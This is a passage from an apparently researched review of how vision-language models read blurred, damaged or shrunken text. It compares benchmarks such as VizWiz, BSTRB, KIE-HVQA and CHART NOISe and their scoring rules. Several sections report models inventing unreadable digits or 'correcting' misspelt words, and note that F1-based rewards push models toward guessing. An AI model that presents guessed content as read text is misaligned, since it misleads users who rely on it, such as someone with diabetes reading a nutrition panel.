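| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% |

People had identified every one of these products, so most of the drop is due to model fragility. The clearest case is rotation, which removes no detail from a picture. Molmo still identified only 34.5% of products when rotation was the only flaw. That figure comes from just 55 photographs, but the gap is large.

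Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who use AI to describe pictures. Most said they usually needed two or three photographs to get the information they wanted, and only six felt very or extremely confident that they knew why a photograph had failed. One complained that it wasn't enough to call a photograph bad because "you have to tell someone how to fix it."

A bad image and missing content call for different fixes. The owner of the blurred can should hold the phone further away. The owner of the milk carton should turn the carton round, since another sharp picture of the same side would not help. Chiu and colleagues trained a network to tell these cases apart. It detected unanswerable questions with an average precision of 74.0 and, among those, identified unrecognisable photographs with an average precision of 87.7.

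Refusing to answer can also withhold useful information. Llama correctly identified the brand in a blurred photo of a can of Great Value kidney beans, but called the contents tomato soup. Garg and colleagues suggest that models should learn to withhold only the doubtful part of an answer. Some participants in the diary study similarly wanted a best guess with a clear warning. VizWiz's labels can't be used to score such answers properly, because they classify each question as either answerable or unanswerable.

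### Borrowing the method for corrupted images

In VizWiz, ten workers judge each image together with its question, and those who decline to answer record why. Corruption benchmarks usually leave these steps out.

A major weakness of VizWiz is that it has no sharp copies of the same scenes to check answers against. If most workers misread a blurred closing time of 16:00 as 18:00, then 18:00 becomes an accepted answer and the error goes unnoticed. If the workers instead mark the question unanswerable and a model reads the time correctly, the answerability label makes the model's answer count as a failure to abstain. The true answers are unknown for the worst photographs, where it would be most interesting to know whether software can extract more detail than people can.

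Of the 1,130 flawed product photographs that Garg and colleagues studied, 59% had more than one flaw. Chiu and colleagues found that almost every pair of flaws tends to occur together, even "too dark" and "too bright", because a phone's flash can leave a bright spot in a dark room. This overlap makes it hard to tell how much blur alone contributes to making a question unanswerable.

Synthetic corruption solves both problems because the clean original exists and software can apply one kind of damage at a time. In *HalluPrism*, Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty (2026) blurred, cropped and darkened VizWiz photographs and added noise to them. They measured how often a model's answer or confidence changed, but did not ask people what the damaged pictures still showed. Their blur has a sigma of 15 pixels, which reduces the contrast of a 40-pixel letter to about 6% of its original value at one cycle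 per letter. A model may be right to switch from an answer to "unanswerable" after such a blur, but the switch still raises its score for sensitivity to damage.

A benchmark's builders could combine the two approaches by starting with sharp photographs and questions that people answer reliably. They would corrupt each photograph and show it, with its question, to ten people who had never seen the original. Each person would answer or choose one of VizWiz's two refusals, without being told to guess. The replies for the shop sign with a closing time of 16:00 might look like this.

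| "16:00" | "18:00" | Refusals | What the blur has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2 | The original label still holds |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | The image now supports a different answer |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | The evidence is gone, or nearly |

Under VizWiz's rule, the question would count as answerable in the top two rows. Only a comparison with the clean original shows that seven people have misread the sign. The builders would also need ten answers from people who see the clean photograph, because people disagree about clear pictures too. They would need a few more from people who see no photograph, to measure how often a guess is right.

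With ImageNet-C's 75 corrupted versions of each photograph, 1,000 questions would need 750,000 replies, ten for each version. At the 13.2 cents and 47 seconds that Chiu and colleagues report for each description, the replies would cost about $99,000 and take 9,800 hours, less time than labeling ACDC took. Testing severity 3 first and then moving up or down according to the replies would require at most three of the five severities, provided that a photograph is never easier to read at a higher severity.

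The refusals should be more specific than VizWiz's. *VB* (2026), a benchmark about what is visible in an image, requires models to give a reason when an image can't support an answer, and uses small edits to check that their judgements change only when the evidence does. For a corrupted version of the street photograph, sensible reasons would be "too blurred", "covered" and "outside the picture". Blurring should mostly lead to "too blurred" and cropping to "outside the picture", so an unexpected reason would suggest that the original photograph or question was at fault.

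The builders would also have to stop models from treating damage itself as a signal to refuse. He and Chen found this problem in TUBench, a benchmark whose makers created unanswerable questions about tables by blanking out cells. A simple classifier could recognise those questions with over 99% accuracy from the image alone. The builders can avoid this by asking several questions about every damaged picture, including some that can still be answered. If the blurred street comes with both "What kind of place is this?" and "When does the shop close?", a model that refuses whenever it detects blur will get the first question wrong.

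## BSTRB: the same text filmed from further and further away

VizWiz has no sharp copies of its blurred photographs. The Blurry Scene Text Recognition Benchmark (BSTRB) avoids this problem by using video. People filmed a piece of text while walking backwards, and the close-up at the start provides the true wording for later frames, where the text is smaller and often blurred. *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes the benchmark and a vision-language model of the same name, trained to read such frames. The model has to write out all the text it can see.

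### Eight seconds of walking backwards

Tang and Shin recruited 244 people online and asked them to film or photograph objects with at least ten words on them, such as food packets and books. Each video starts close to the text and lasts about 8 seconds. Of the 1,699 videos, 1,413 passed filtering, and software extracted up to six frames from each, giving 8,398 images. A pilot study supplied another 977 photographs.

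In the videos, the text shrinks, the camera shakes and compression discards fine detail. Tracking software follows the object and crops each frame to it, so the models don't see the rest of the room.

GPT-5 drafted each label from the close-up. A human expert then checked the labels for all the validation and test videos and photos, and changed 20% of the video labels and 56% of the photo labels. Most of the mistakes in the photo labels were omissions. In 101 of 277 cases, the expert's text was more than three times as long as GPT-5's. Nobody checked the labels of the 1,133 training videos, but if they resemble the reviewed ones, about 80% are correct.

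Software also measures the height of every word in the first frame and takes the median, h₀. It often can't find the words in later frames, so Tang and Shin estimate their height from the size of the whole object:

h_t = h₀ × √(W_t H_t) / √(W₀ H₀)

W and H are the width and height of the box around the object, in the first frame and in frame t. If a jar's box shrinks from 600 × 900 pixels to 200 × 300, text 30 pixels high shrinks to 10. Across the benchmark, the median text height falls from 28.0 pixels in the first frame to 10.9 in the last, and the text is below 20 pixels high in half of all frames.

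Tang and Shin have not compared these estimates with heights measured in the later frames. Some are probably too high, because if a jar doesn't fit in the close-up, its bounding box stops at the edge of the picture and the jar seems to shrink less than it really does. The median also hides a lot of variation, since a cereal box might have a brand name 100 pixels high and a list of ingredients 8 pixels high.

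### Twenty pixels on a packet, five on a chart

Tang and Shin mainly score a transcript by how many words it shares with the label, in any order. If the label has N words, the transcript has M, and they share O, then

F1 = 2O / (N + M)

On the video frames, this score starts to fall when the text shrinks to about 20 pixels high. For comparison, Tang and Shin had the models read 50 computer-generated eye charts with perfectly sharp letters. Most models got at least 90% of the characters right at about 5 pixels, though GPT-5 needed 6.3 and the older GPT-4o needed 7.2.

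Other tests on clean text give similar limits. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, printed random five-character codes, which can't be guessed from context. On a small image, all seven models could read half the codes at 6 pixels or less. *Reading in the Dark with Foveated Event Vision* (2025) found that errors rise steeply once lower-case letters are less than 6 or 7 pixels high. At a normal reading distance of 50 cm, a typical smart-glasses camera captures 12-point print at about 6.7 pixels per letter, which leaves almost no margin for blur.

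The fourfold gap arises partly because pixels in real footage contain less detail. As Ohnishi and Oda point out, six samples across a letter should in theory be enough to identify it, so a limit of 5 pixels on a sharp chart is close to the minimum for any reader. In a video frame, blur can remove most of the fine detail from even a 20-pixel letter, as in the street photograph.

The two limits also measure different things. The 5-pixel limit on the charts is the smallest size at which most models are still accurate, while the 20-pixel limit on the video frames is the size at which scores begin to drop. The chart score counts single characters and the video score counts whole words, which are harder to get right. If a model reads each character correctly 90% of the time, independently, it gets only 59% of five-letter words right. The 20-pixel figure is also the median height in a frame, so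 many of the frame's words are smaller.

Online services can make small text harder to read by shrinking large images before the model receives them. On a canvas of 8,000 × 6,000 pixels, the models that Vohra and Xu tested at default settings needed codes to be 12 to 15 pixels high to read them, except for OpenAI's, because its service rejected the image. Shrinking probably explains little of the gap in BSTRB because the crops are much smaller. Their typical size falls from about 1,100 pixels in the first frame to 311 in the last.

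### How an 8B model matched much larger ones

Tang and Shin made Hawkeye by training existing Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters further on BSTRB's training videos. Over the 1,572 test images, Hawkeye 8B has an average F1 of 0.730, about the same as Qwen3-VL-235B (0.731), GPT-6 Astra (0.719) and Kimi K2.6 (0.718). On video frames with text at or below 20 pixels, it scores 3.7 to 6.0 points higher than all three, but on the pilot photographs it scores 0.655, below GPT-6 Astra's 0.773. The comparison excludes Anthropic models because they declined to reproduce the long passages from copyrighted books in the test set.

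All these results are for a single pass, in which a model answers one prompt once, without zooming in or rereading. Tang and Shin chose this setting because smart glasses need to start reading aloud within a second. They say longer visual reasoning substantially improves the results but takes 1 to 7 minutes per image. The 20-pixel limit therefore applies to quick reading, and images of smaller text can still contain evidence of what it says.

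The way a model receives an image can also affect its score. In a separate test on questions about small objects, Vohra and Xu sent Claude each photograph whole, and then as an overview with sections cut from the original. Even for photographs that Claude received at full size, adding the sections raised accuracy by 12.2 points for the smaller Claude model and 5.3 for the larger one, perhaps because a small object fills more of a section than of the whole photograph. Tang and Shin enlarged the images threefold for Hawkeye but not for the original Qwen models, so some of Hawkeye's advantage over those models may come from the enlargement.

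Its lead over the commercial models may also depend partly on how the benchmark scores blank answers. Every model had instructions to write nothing if it saw no legible text. On frames with text at or below 20 pixels, GPT-6 Astra left 7.4% of its answers blank and GPT-5 left 14.5% blank. A blank scores zero, even if nobody could read the frame. If GPT-6 Astra had guessed on the frames it left blank and averaged 0.3 on them, its overall score on small text would have been 2.2 points higher.

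### Does supplying "Calories" count as reading?

American food packaging has a standard panel headed "Nutrition Facts", so a model that recognises the heading can infer the word "Calories" without reading it. Tang and Shin describe this kind of inference as a strength of vision-language models. In one of their examples, the 4B version of Hawkeye transcribes a whole panel from a smart-glasses image of only 212 × 384 pixels, while the original Qwen model stops after the calorie line.

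About 70 of the 100 words in Hawkeye's transcript are standard wording, including a long footnote about daily values. The other 30 are mostly quantities that vary by food. If the true label also has 100 words, a model that recognised only the heading, reproduced the standard wording from memory and got everything else wrong would have an F1 of 0.70, close to Hawkeye's average on the whole benchmark.

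The transcript also lists 35 grams of carbohydrate in a 20-gram serving, which is impossible. The serving size is probably the mistake, because the fat, carbohydrate and protein that Hawkeye lists add up to 200 calories, matching the calorie line. The transcript would probably score well, but it could badly mislead someone with diabetes who relied on the glasses to measure a portion.

People also use context when they read, and it would be odd not to count that as reading. Pelli and Tillman (2007), in *Parts, Wholes, and Context in Reading*, measured how much 11 people slowed down when the text had substituted letters, alternating capitals or shuffled words. Recognising letters accounted for 62% of their reading speed, sentence context for 22% and the shapes of whole words for 16%.

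"Calories" is a reasonable answer when the heading is legible, because a viewer who knows the standard layout can infer that the word is there. The heading gives no clue to the number next to it. The number is usually what matters to a user, but F1 gives equal credit for the word and the number.

Unusual spellings are a better test of whether a model reads the letters. In *When VLMs Trust Context*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) generated images with misspelt signs, such as "dolphiin" beside a dolphin. The 15 models they tested returned the normal spelling for between 8% and 59% of the unblurred signs. Blurring the sign raised that rate for every model, including from 19% to 40% for GPT-5.5. Covering the rest of the scene with grey lowered the rate for all four models tested this way.

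Models sometimes correct text even when it is legible and has no surrounding scene. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) scrambled the letters inside some words on clean printed pages. In 59% of the cases where olmOCR-2-7B, a document-reading model, got one of these words wrong, it had restored the original spelling. Traditional text-recognition software never did so, and neither did Gemini 3 Flash, so vision-language models don't all have this problem. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast between models and traditional software after altering characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic text. BSTRB would seldom reveal this, because most words on a food packet are the ones a model would expect.

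### When guessing pays

F1 also rewards guessing. Adding a word to a transcript raises the expected score if the word's chance of being right is more than half the current F1. That threshold is 35% when F1 is 0.7 and only 15% when F1 is 0.3, so F1 rewards guessing most on the frames that are hardest to read. Hawkeye's training includes a reinforcement learning stage with F1 as the reward, which directly encourages such guesses.

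Tang and Shin distinguish reading from guessing by counting how many words in the label each model gets right, misreads or misses, and how many extra words it inserts. The misread shares below are calculated from the correct and missed shares.

| Model | Correct | Misread | Missed | Extra words per word in the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 57% | 19% | 24% | 1.83 |
| Hawkeye 4B | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0.80 |
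| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 15% | 24% | 1.26 |
| Hawkeye 8B | 70% | 12% | 18% | 0.60 |

Hawkeye's figures for misread and inserted words both fell, so it probably didn't improve only by guessing more often. But much of the fall in inserted words comes from fewer repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. Tang and Shin also report results without these loops. For text at or below 20 pixels, 24.7% of the words that Hawkeye 8B wrote were absent from the label, compared with 21.4% for the original Qwen model, a difference too small to be conclusive. GPT-5's figure was only 6.3%, but GPT-5 left more frames blank.

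These counts can reveal only wrong guesses, because a word like "Calories" counts as correct whether the model read it or inferred it from the heading. *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs* suggests a different approach, in which a model transcribes everything but puts tags around the parts it predicts are unreliable. A user would then know which numbers to check.

### From reading to answering

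Many users want the answer to a question and don't need a full transcript. *Beyond OCR Accuracy* (Vatsi, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 7,000 questions about text in 4,013 blurred images. Motion blur in drone footage motivated the study, but all its published results use a Gaussian blur with a sigma of 5 pixels. Two of the systems transcribe the text and pass it to the same small language model, which answers the question. Their character error rate is the number of corrections a transcript needs, divided by the length of the true text.

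| Text reader | Character error rate | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR | 0.42 | 42.83% |
| SA-DBNet and TrOCR | 0.46 | 57.50% |

The system with more character errors answered more questions correctly. Vatsi and colleagues suggest this is because some errors matter more than others. That makes sense, since a transcript of the shop sign can garble the shop's name and still give the right closing time, while one that misreads only the 6 in 16:00 gives the wrong time.

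However, the published scores are inconsistent. The study also reports an average measure of how closely the answers match, in which an exact match scores 1 and no answer scores below 0. By the published formula, this average can't be lower than the share of exact matches, but the second system averages 0.54 with 57.50% exact matches. The two measures may treat capitals or spacing differently, but until someone explains the discrepancy, the comparison is weak evidence.

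Vatsi and colleagues checked by hand that the questions were correct and clear, but they don't report checking whether people could answer them from the blurred images. At one cycle per letter, the blur would leave a 40-pixel letter with 73% of its contrast and a 10-pixel letter with less than 1%, so some questions may well have become unanswerable.

Models can also fail to use text they can read. Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, tested Qwen3-VL-8B on images of clean text that contained the answers to questions. With characters 15 pixels high, the model could transcribe the answer for 84% of the questions. It answered 66.4% of those questions correctly from its own transcript, but only 55.7% from the image. The gap became small only at 24 pixels. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that the text was illegible, and asking for a transcript can help show whether the model failed to read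 the text or failed to use it.

### Has anyone read the distant frames?

Tang and Shin describe Hawkeye as approaching the limit of human eyesight, but they report no test of whether people can read the distant frames. The expert wrote one transcript for each video, and that transcript became the label for all of its frames, including the distant ones.

The BSTRB paper acknowledges that the label for a distant frame may include words that are no longer visible in it, which would reward a model for guessing. The paper raises this problem for the training labels, but it also affects the test labels. The expert's review made the wording more accurate but didn't establish which words remain legible as the camera moves away.

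Testing people would take fairly little work. The 1,331 test frames have about 77 words each, so transcribing every frame once at 30 words a minute would take around 57 hours. Several readers per frame would give a better measure. Each reader should see only one frame from any video, because someone who has already seen the close-up may remember the words. Readers should leave gaps where they can't read a word.

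Veit, Matera and colleagues (2016) used a simpler remedy in *COCO-Text*, a dataset that adds text labels to 63,686 COCO images. Annotators drew boxes around pieces of text, marked each one as legible or illegible, and transcribed only the legible ones. Recognition is scored only on the legible text, so a model gets no credit for correctly guessing an illegible word.

Illegible text makes up 39.7% of the dataset's annotated text regions, and the true share is probably higher. When experts rechecked 1,000 of the images, they found that the original annotators had spotted 84% of the legible text but only 39% of the illegible text, or 57% overall. These figures imply that about 60% of the text in those images was illegible.

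The tags agreed with the experts' judgement 87% of the time. In borderline cases, the original annotators tended to call text illegible, while the experts leaned slightly towards calling it legible. Legibility is therefore partly a matter of opinion, as were judgements about the dark regions in ACDC, so several votes per word would be better than one.

BSTRB could use the same kind of tag, but it would need one for each word in each frame. "Calories" might be legible in the first four frames and illegible in the last two, where the scoring program would ignore it. A tag for a whole word is still too coarse for prices and times, because a blurred "16:00" may have three clear digits and one that could be a 6 or an 8.

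## KIE-HVQA: documents with some characters destroyed

KIE-HVQA is a set of questions about damaged identity cards, receipts, invoices and prescriptions, with 400 test items and 2,000 training items. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at ByteDance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, introduced it in *Seeing is Believing?* KIE stands for key information extraction, or pulling particular values, such as a total or a date of birth, out of a document. The dataset records how legible each character in an answer is, which is the level of detail needed for prices and times.

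When a digit is unreadable, a model often supplies a plausible one. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how much carbohydrate a food contains per 100 grams, and damage to the image of the packet hides the second digit of the figure. Qwen2-VL-7B answered 54.1 grams, but only "5_.1" is legible, where the underscore stands for the hidden digit.

### Damage aimed at the answer

He et al. damaged the characters that make up each answer, so every item tests how a model handles the damage. One drawback is that the damage also marks where the answer is.

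They took 100 questions from OCRBench, an existing test of text reading, and more images from WildReceipt, a collection of receipts. They also had GPT-4o draw 200 templates for identity cards and other documents, and filled these with invented details to protect privacy. In the conference version of the paper, He and colleagues describe the process for the OCRBench questions:

1. Software finds the text and locates each character of the answer.
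2. GPT-4o puts the characters in reading order, which the software may have mixed up.
3. A program damages the characters at random.
4. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B each look at a cropped picture of every damaged character and judge whether it is visible.
5. If the two models disagree, a human expert decides.

The expected answer depends on which of three categories each character belongs to.

| Category | What the answer should contain |
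|---|---|
| Legible | The character |
| Partially obscured but human-recognizable | The character, with a tag marking it as partly hidden |
| Unrecognizable | A gap |

The paper illustrates this with the word "Beautiful", with the "e" partly covered and the "t" and "i" completely hidden. The correct transcript tags the "e" and leaves a gap for the other two letters, even though a reader of English could fill them in. This is overly strict for a word, but it makes sense for a number, because hidden digits usually can't be inferred from the visible ones.

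People judged few of the characters, despite the name of the middle category. If GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B both label a damaged digit invisible, no person checks the label. KIE-HVQA also evaluates both models, although their labels helped determine its answers. Judging each character alone prevents the models from guessing it from its neighbours, but it also ignores any evidence elsewhere on the page.

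### An invoice total with a missing digit

Suppose an invoice has a total of 1,386 and damage destroys the third digit, leaving 1,3_6. KIE-HVQA compares answers by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other:

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer string

The table compares four possible answers under different scoring rules and omits the comma. KIE-HVQA's final-answer score uses the rule in the fourth column.

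| Model's answer | Exact match with 1386 | Similarity to 1386 | Similarity to 13_6 | Only a refusal counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1386 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1356 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 13_6 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the original number remains the gold answer, guessing a destroyed digit scores better than leaving a gap. A random digit is right one time in ten, while an answer with a gap never matches exactly. Under the more forgiving similarity score, a guess still averages 0.775, compared with 0.75 for a gap. ANLS, the usual score for questions about documents, averages this kind of similarity over all questions, so a system can report the wrong total and still get three quarters of the marks for that question.

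When the reference answer is 13_6, leaving the gap scores best, but the penalty for inventing a digit shrinks as the number gets longer. In an 18-digit identity number, one invented digit lowers the score by less than 6%. KIE-HVQA partly compensates for this by also scoring the clear and unclear characters separately.

A rule that accepts only a refusal discards useful information. A total that reads 1,3_6 must lie between 1,306 and 1,396, which is enough to show that the bill is under a limit of 1,500. Losing the first digit would be much worse, because the total could range from 1,386 to 9,386. All the rules in the table treat the two losses the same way.

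The rest of the invoice may also reveal the missing digit. If the line items are 420, 516 and 450, they add up to 1,386, so the digit is an 8. Even a unit price can be enough. If the invoice is for an unknown number of chairs at 18 each, the total must be a multiple of 18, and only 1,386 fits 1,3_6. In both cases a reader can still work out the original label from the image, although the digit itself is illegible. KIE-HVQA's judges see one character at a time, so they can't take this into account. A model that adds up the line items and answers 1,386 would lose a quarter of the marks for its final answer.

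A digit restored from a sum is only as reliable as the invoice's arithmetic, so someone checking invoices for mistakes needs to know that the 8 was calculated. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella et al., 2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, classes plausible text as a hallucination if it has no direct visual evidence. Under this definition, mistaking a damaged "e" for a "c" is an ordinary reading error. Taken strictly, the definition would make even the correct 8 a hallucination, which seems too harsh if the model shows its sum.

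### Low scores on clear characters

The scores below are similarities multiplied by 100, and the last column averages the other three.

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8 | 33.7 | 26.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| He and colleagues' 7B model | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

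GPT-4o probably scored so low on clear characters, and lower than on damaged ones, because it failed to sort the characters into categories as instructed, not because it couldn't read them. It scored 163 out of 200 on OCRBench's ordinary questions about key information. He and colleagues had trained their own model on worked examples of the sorting task. This training alone brought its average to 52.2, and reinforcement learning then raised it further.

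In another of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly reads a sodium content as 224 milligrams, but He and colleagues present the answer as a failure because it doesn't mark the middle digit as partly hidden. The benchmark therefore tests both reading and reporting doubt, so a low score doesn't show which one the model did badly.

The published results also appear to contain copying errors. Two Qwen models of very different sizes have identical figures in all 16 columns, and two InternVL models match on all four identity-card figures. Small differences between models therefore mean little.

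Later researchers don't always use the separate scores for clear and unclear characters. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026), which tests a method for reducing hallucinations, reports only overall similarity and the accuracy on text that matters to the question. Separate scores are at least useful in training. When He and colleagues rewarded their model only for its final answer, it scored 54.1 on unclear characters instead of 61.3.

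### Dots per inch and the choice of reader

KIE-HVQA relies mainly on two models to decide which characters are lost. Tests at different scan resolutions show why that is risky.

In *Context-Independent OCR with Multimodal LLMs*, Inoue (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on single Japanese characters, so the models had no neighbouring text to infer from. The 100 characters ranged from simple to complex, and each appeared at four sizes. The largest size, 40 pixels, corresponds to 10-point print scanned at about 300 pixels per inch, and the smallest, 10 pixels, to the same print at about 75 pixels per inch.

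At 300 pixels per inch, the two models did about as well as Azure, Microsoft's conventional text-recognition service. Below 150, their accuracy fell and Azure did better on the same characters, so some of the characters the models misread were still legible.

These limits shouldn't be applied directly to digits, which have far fewer strokes. Even at the largest size, GPT-4o read 丼 (a bowl of rice) as 井 (a well), which lacks one short stroke. It also read 一 ("one") as a hyphen, a more understandable mistake because the two can often be told apart only from the surrounding text.

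Bondarenko and Nikitin (2026), in *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both*, found that conventional software did much worse than a VLM. They entered a competition in which systems answer arithmetic questions about PDF documents and cite the paragraph they used. Their system answered 85% of the practice questions correctly but only 13.6% of those in the final test, where the documents turned out to be low-resolution scans with a watermark.

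They re-rendered the practice documents as 72-dpi greyscale JPEGs with a similar watermark. The same language model then answered the same 217 questions, using page text transcribed by either a small VLM or Tesseract, a widely used text-recognition program.

| Pages | Reader | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clean practice documents | None needed | 0.825 |
| 72-dpi JPEGs of the same documents | VLM | 0.756 |
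| 72-dpi JPEGs of the same documents | Tesseract | 0.244 |
| Scans in the final test | VLM | 0.176 |
| Scans in the final test | Tesseract | 0.025 |

The system lost 70% of its correct answers to the damage when Tesseract read the pages, but only about 8% when the VLM read them. Guessing can't explain much of the difference, because the answers depend on numbers invented for the competition. Context probably helped the VLM with the paragraph codes, though, since they run in a predictable sequence in the practice documents. Tesseract garbled the codes so badly that none of its citations matched.

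The winning team scored 85% on the scans in the final test, although the results from these two readers alone would suggest that the scans were almost unreadable. Bondarenko and Nikitin conclude that their simulation underestimated the damage. The real documents were also longer, and their paragraph codes followed no pattern that a model could use to repair them.

One reader's failure therefore doesn't show that text is illegible. Using several different readers gives a better estimate, but a person might still be able to read text that all of them fail to read, such as a digit that both of KIE-HVQA's judges label invisible.

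Further training can have the same effect as a new reader. In Vatsi and colleagues' study of heavily blurred text, training TrOCR on blurred examples raised the system's accuracy from 28% to 57.5% on the same images. Those results have the unexplained inconsistency described earlier, but if the gain is real, much of the text was legible all along.

### Pages that shrink on the way to the model

A stored scan can be perfectly legible while the shrunken or compressed copy that reaches the model is not.

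*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) examines which source models trust when an image and a text disagree. In one example, the question asks for an invoice number that is 100001 in the image and 52479 in the text. The researchers shrink the document scans from an average of 4.18 million pixels to about 276,000 (roughly 525 × 525) to match the everyday photographs in another dataset.

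Each side of the page shrinks to about a quarter of its length, so a digit 28 pixels high becomes 7 pixels high. Giving the images equal pixel counts removes one difference between the datasets, but it may make the invoice number unreadable. If it does, it is reasonable for a model to rely on the text.

Looking again at the original can recover detail lost in this way. *InSight-doc* (2026) presents a model that starts with low-resolution pages and can then inspect parts of them more closely. Starting at 50 dpi, it averaged 66.9% on four sets of document questions, 16.4 points above Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it was built from. Starting at 100 dpi, it averaged 72.6%, only 4.3 points above Qwen3-VL-8B. Halving the resolution therefore lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average from 68.3% to 50.5%, although the original files were intact.

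Scores on shrunken pages may also include many guesses. *VisualDeltas* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept half of its full-size accuracy on two sets of table questions when the images were shrunk to 10% of their original width and height. A digit originally 30 pixels high is then only 3 pixels high, so unless the tables had very large print, the model can't have read most of the numbers it needed.

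JPEG compression does more harm to small print if the image has already been shrunk. A 10-point digit spans three or four of JPEG's 8-pixel blocks at 300 dpi but can fit inside one at 72 dpi, so the same quality setting leaves far less data to describe the digit.

### Who checked the damaged pages?

Recent document benchmarks usually keep the answers from the clean pages. *RobustVisRAG* (2026) degrades the documents in more than 360,000 question–document pairs and leaves every answer unchanged. *ExtractBench* (2026) passes 38 documents through simulated photocopiers, fax machines and phone cameras. To keep its position labels accurate, it leaves out creased and curved pages, where the new position of each word couldn't be calculated exactly, but it copies the expected values from the clean documents.

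PureDocBench is an exception. The benchmark, introduced in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), tests how well models convert a whole page into text, tables and formulas. Each of its 1,475 pages has a clean version, a digitally degraded version and a "real" version, such as a phone photograph of a printout or a screenshot compressed by social media. Across 58 models, the average score was 11.6 points lower on the real versions than on the clean ones.

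The researchers selected 492 long or narrow pages whose text was most likely to have become too small. Two annotators used zoom to examine every version of these pages and found 83 real versions whose text they couldn't reliably verify. One of these had lost details that included a high-voltage warning. Removing the 83 pages raised scores on the real versions by 2.3 points on average, so unreadable pages account for roughly a fifth of the drop. No model moved more than two places in the ranking.

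The true number of unreadable pages may well be higher. The annotators didn't inspect the other 983 pages, some of which could be blurred or badly lit. They also saw the clean version of each page, which makes faint text much easier to recognise.

Removing whole pages can also remove readable text. If every page has equal weight, the published averages imply that Gemini 3.6 Flash scored about 49 out of 100 on the 83 "unreadable" pages, probably because headings and other large print had survived. Labels for individual characters, like KIE-HVQA's, would allow the test to leave out only the lost characters and keep the rest of the page.

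In Huang, Wu and colleagues' *DocIntent* (2026), a model first judges whether a photographed document is clear enough to answer a particular question. If it isn't, the model chooses a tool to repair the worst problem, such as blur or shadow, and then compares the page before and after. It discards the repair if the relevant text has become harder to read.

This raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score on WildDoc, a benchmark of photographed documents, from 83.0 to 84.3, and that of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B from 68.5 to 71.6. Sharpening a photograph can't add information about the original page, so these gains probably come from evidence in the original photographs that the models had failed to use. GPT-5.2 scored 62.9 on the unrepaired photographs, 20 points below Gemini, so more than half of the marks it lost were probably also for text that was still legible.

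## CHART NOISe: charts too damaged to read

A chart shows many of its numbers as positions, lengths and colours, so damage can hide a value even when every printed character is legible. For example, if a chart has a line for each of two countries and fading makes the lines look the same colour, a viewer can't tell which is which. CHART NOISe, which Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Losing the Plot*, tests VLMs on damaged charts and uses the clean charts' answers as the answer key.

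### Find the false statement

The questions imitate an item in the English section of Korea's university entrance exam, in which the candidate sees a chart with five statements about it and has to find the false one. Shin and colleagues drew 200 charts at random from an existing collection and kept 100 that were complex enough. ChatGPT and Gemini wrote a question for each, and the researchers revised those that were wrong or too simple.

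*CHART NOISe* tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. All three answered at least 88% of the questions from real Korean school exams correctly, but on the new questions with clean charts they scored 70, 76 and 88 out of 100. Much newer models can still fail on clean charts. The best system passes 45.0% of trials on *Chartography* (2026), a set of 100 expert-written tasks screened to be hard for frontier models.

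The question format affects how much damage an item can survive. A reader can find the false statement either by seeing that it conflicts with the chart or by confirming the other four. Suppose the evidence for each statement survives with probability p, independently of the rest. The reader can then establish the answer with probability

p + (1 − p)p⁴

If half of the evidence is gone, a reader can work out the answer from what remains 53% of the time. A reader who otherwise guesses among the unchecked statements would score 69% on average, about what GPT-4o scored on clean charts. A reader can therefore score respectably on damaged charts even when much of the evidence is missing.

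### No snow on a bar chart

Shin and colleagues started from the 19 corruptions in the ImageNet-C family. They dropped fog, frost and snow because these don't occur on documents, and glass blur because they considered it an unnatural distortion for a chart. They also left out five that they rated as only moderately relevant, including elastic transform and zoom blur, and ran the models on the remaining ten. They used severity 2 as "minor" damage and severity 4 as "major".

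This selection makes the damage more realistic, but it doesn't test whether the questions can still be answered from the damaged charts. One of the ten corruptions changes colour saturation, and the researchers kept it because it distorts information that charts encode in colour.

The table gives the number of correct answers out of 100 for most of the major corruptions. The numbers in brackets are how many replies flagged poor image quality or asked for clarification.

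| Damage | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 76 | 88 |
| Defocus blur | 54 (20) | 51 (9) | 50 (11) |
| Gaussian blur | 45 (16) | 54 (11) | 54 (11) |
| Motion blur | 49 (6) | 45 (25) | 77 |
| Lower contrast | 63 | 57 (1) | 57 (1) |
| Impulse noise | 59 | 67 (2) | 67 (2) |
| Pixelation | 55 | 72 | 79 |
| JPEG compression | 61 | 75 | 85 |

Claude and Gemini have identical entries in three rows, including the flags, which may be a copying error. If the printed figures are correct, the models flagged 12% of the charts with major blur but only 6 of the 2,100 with other major damage.

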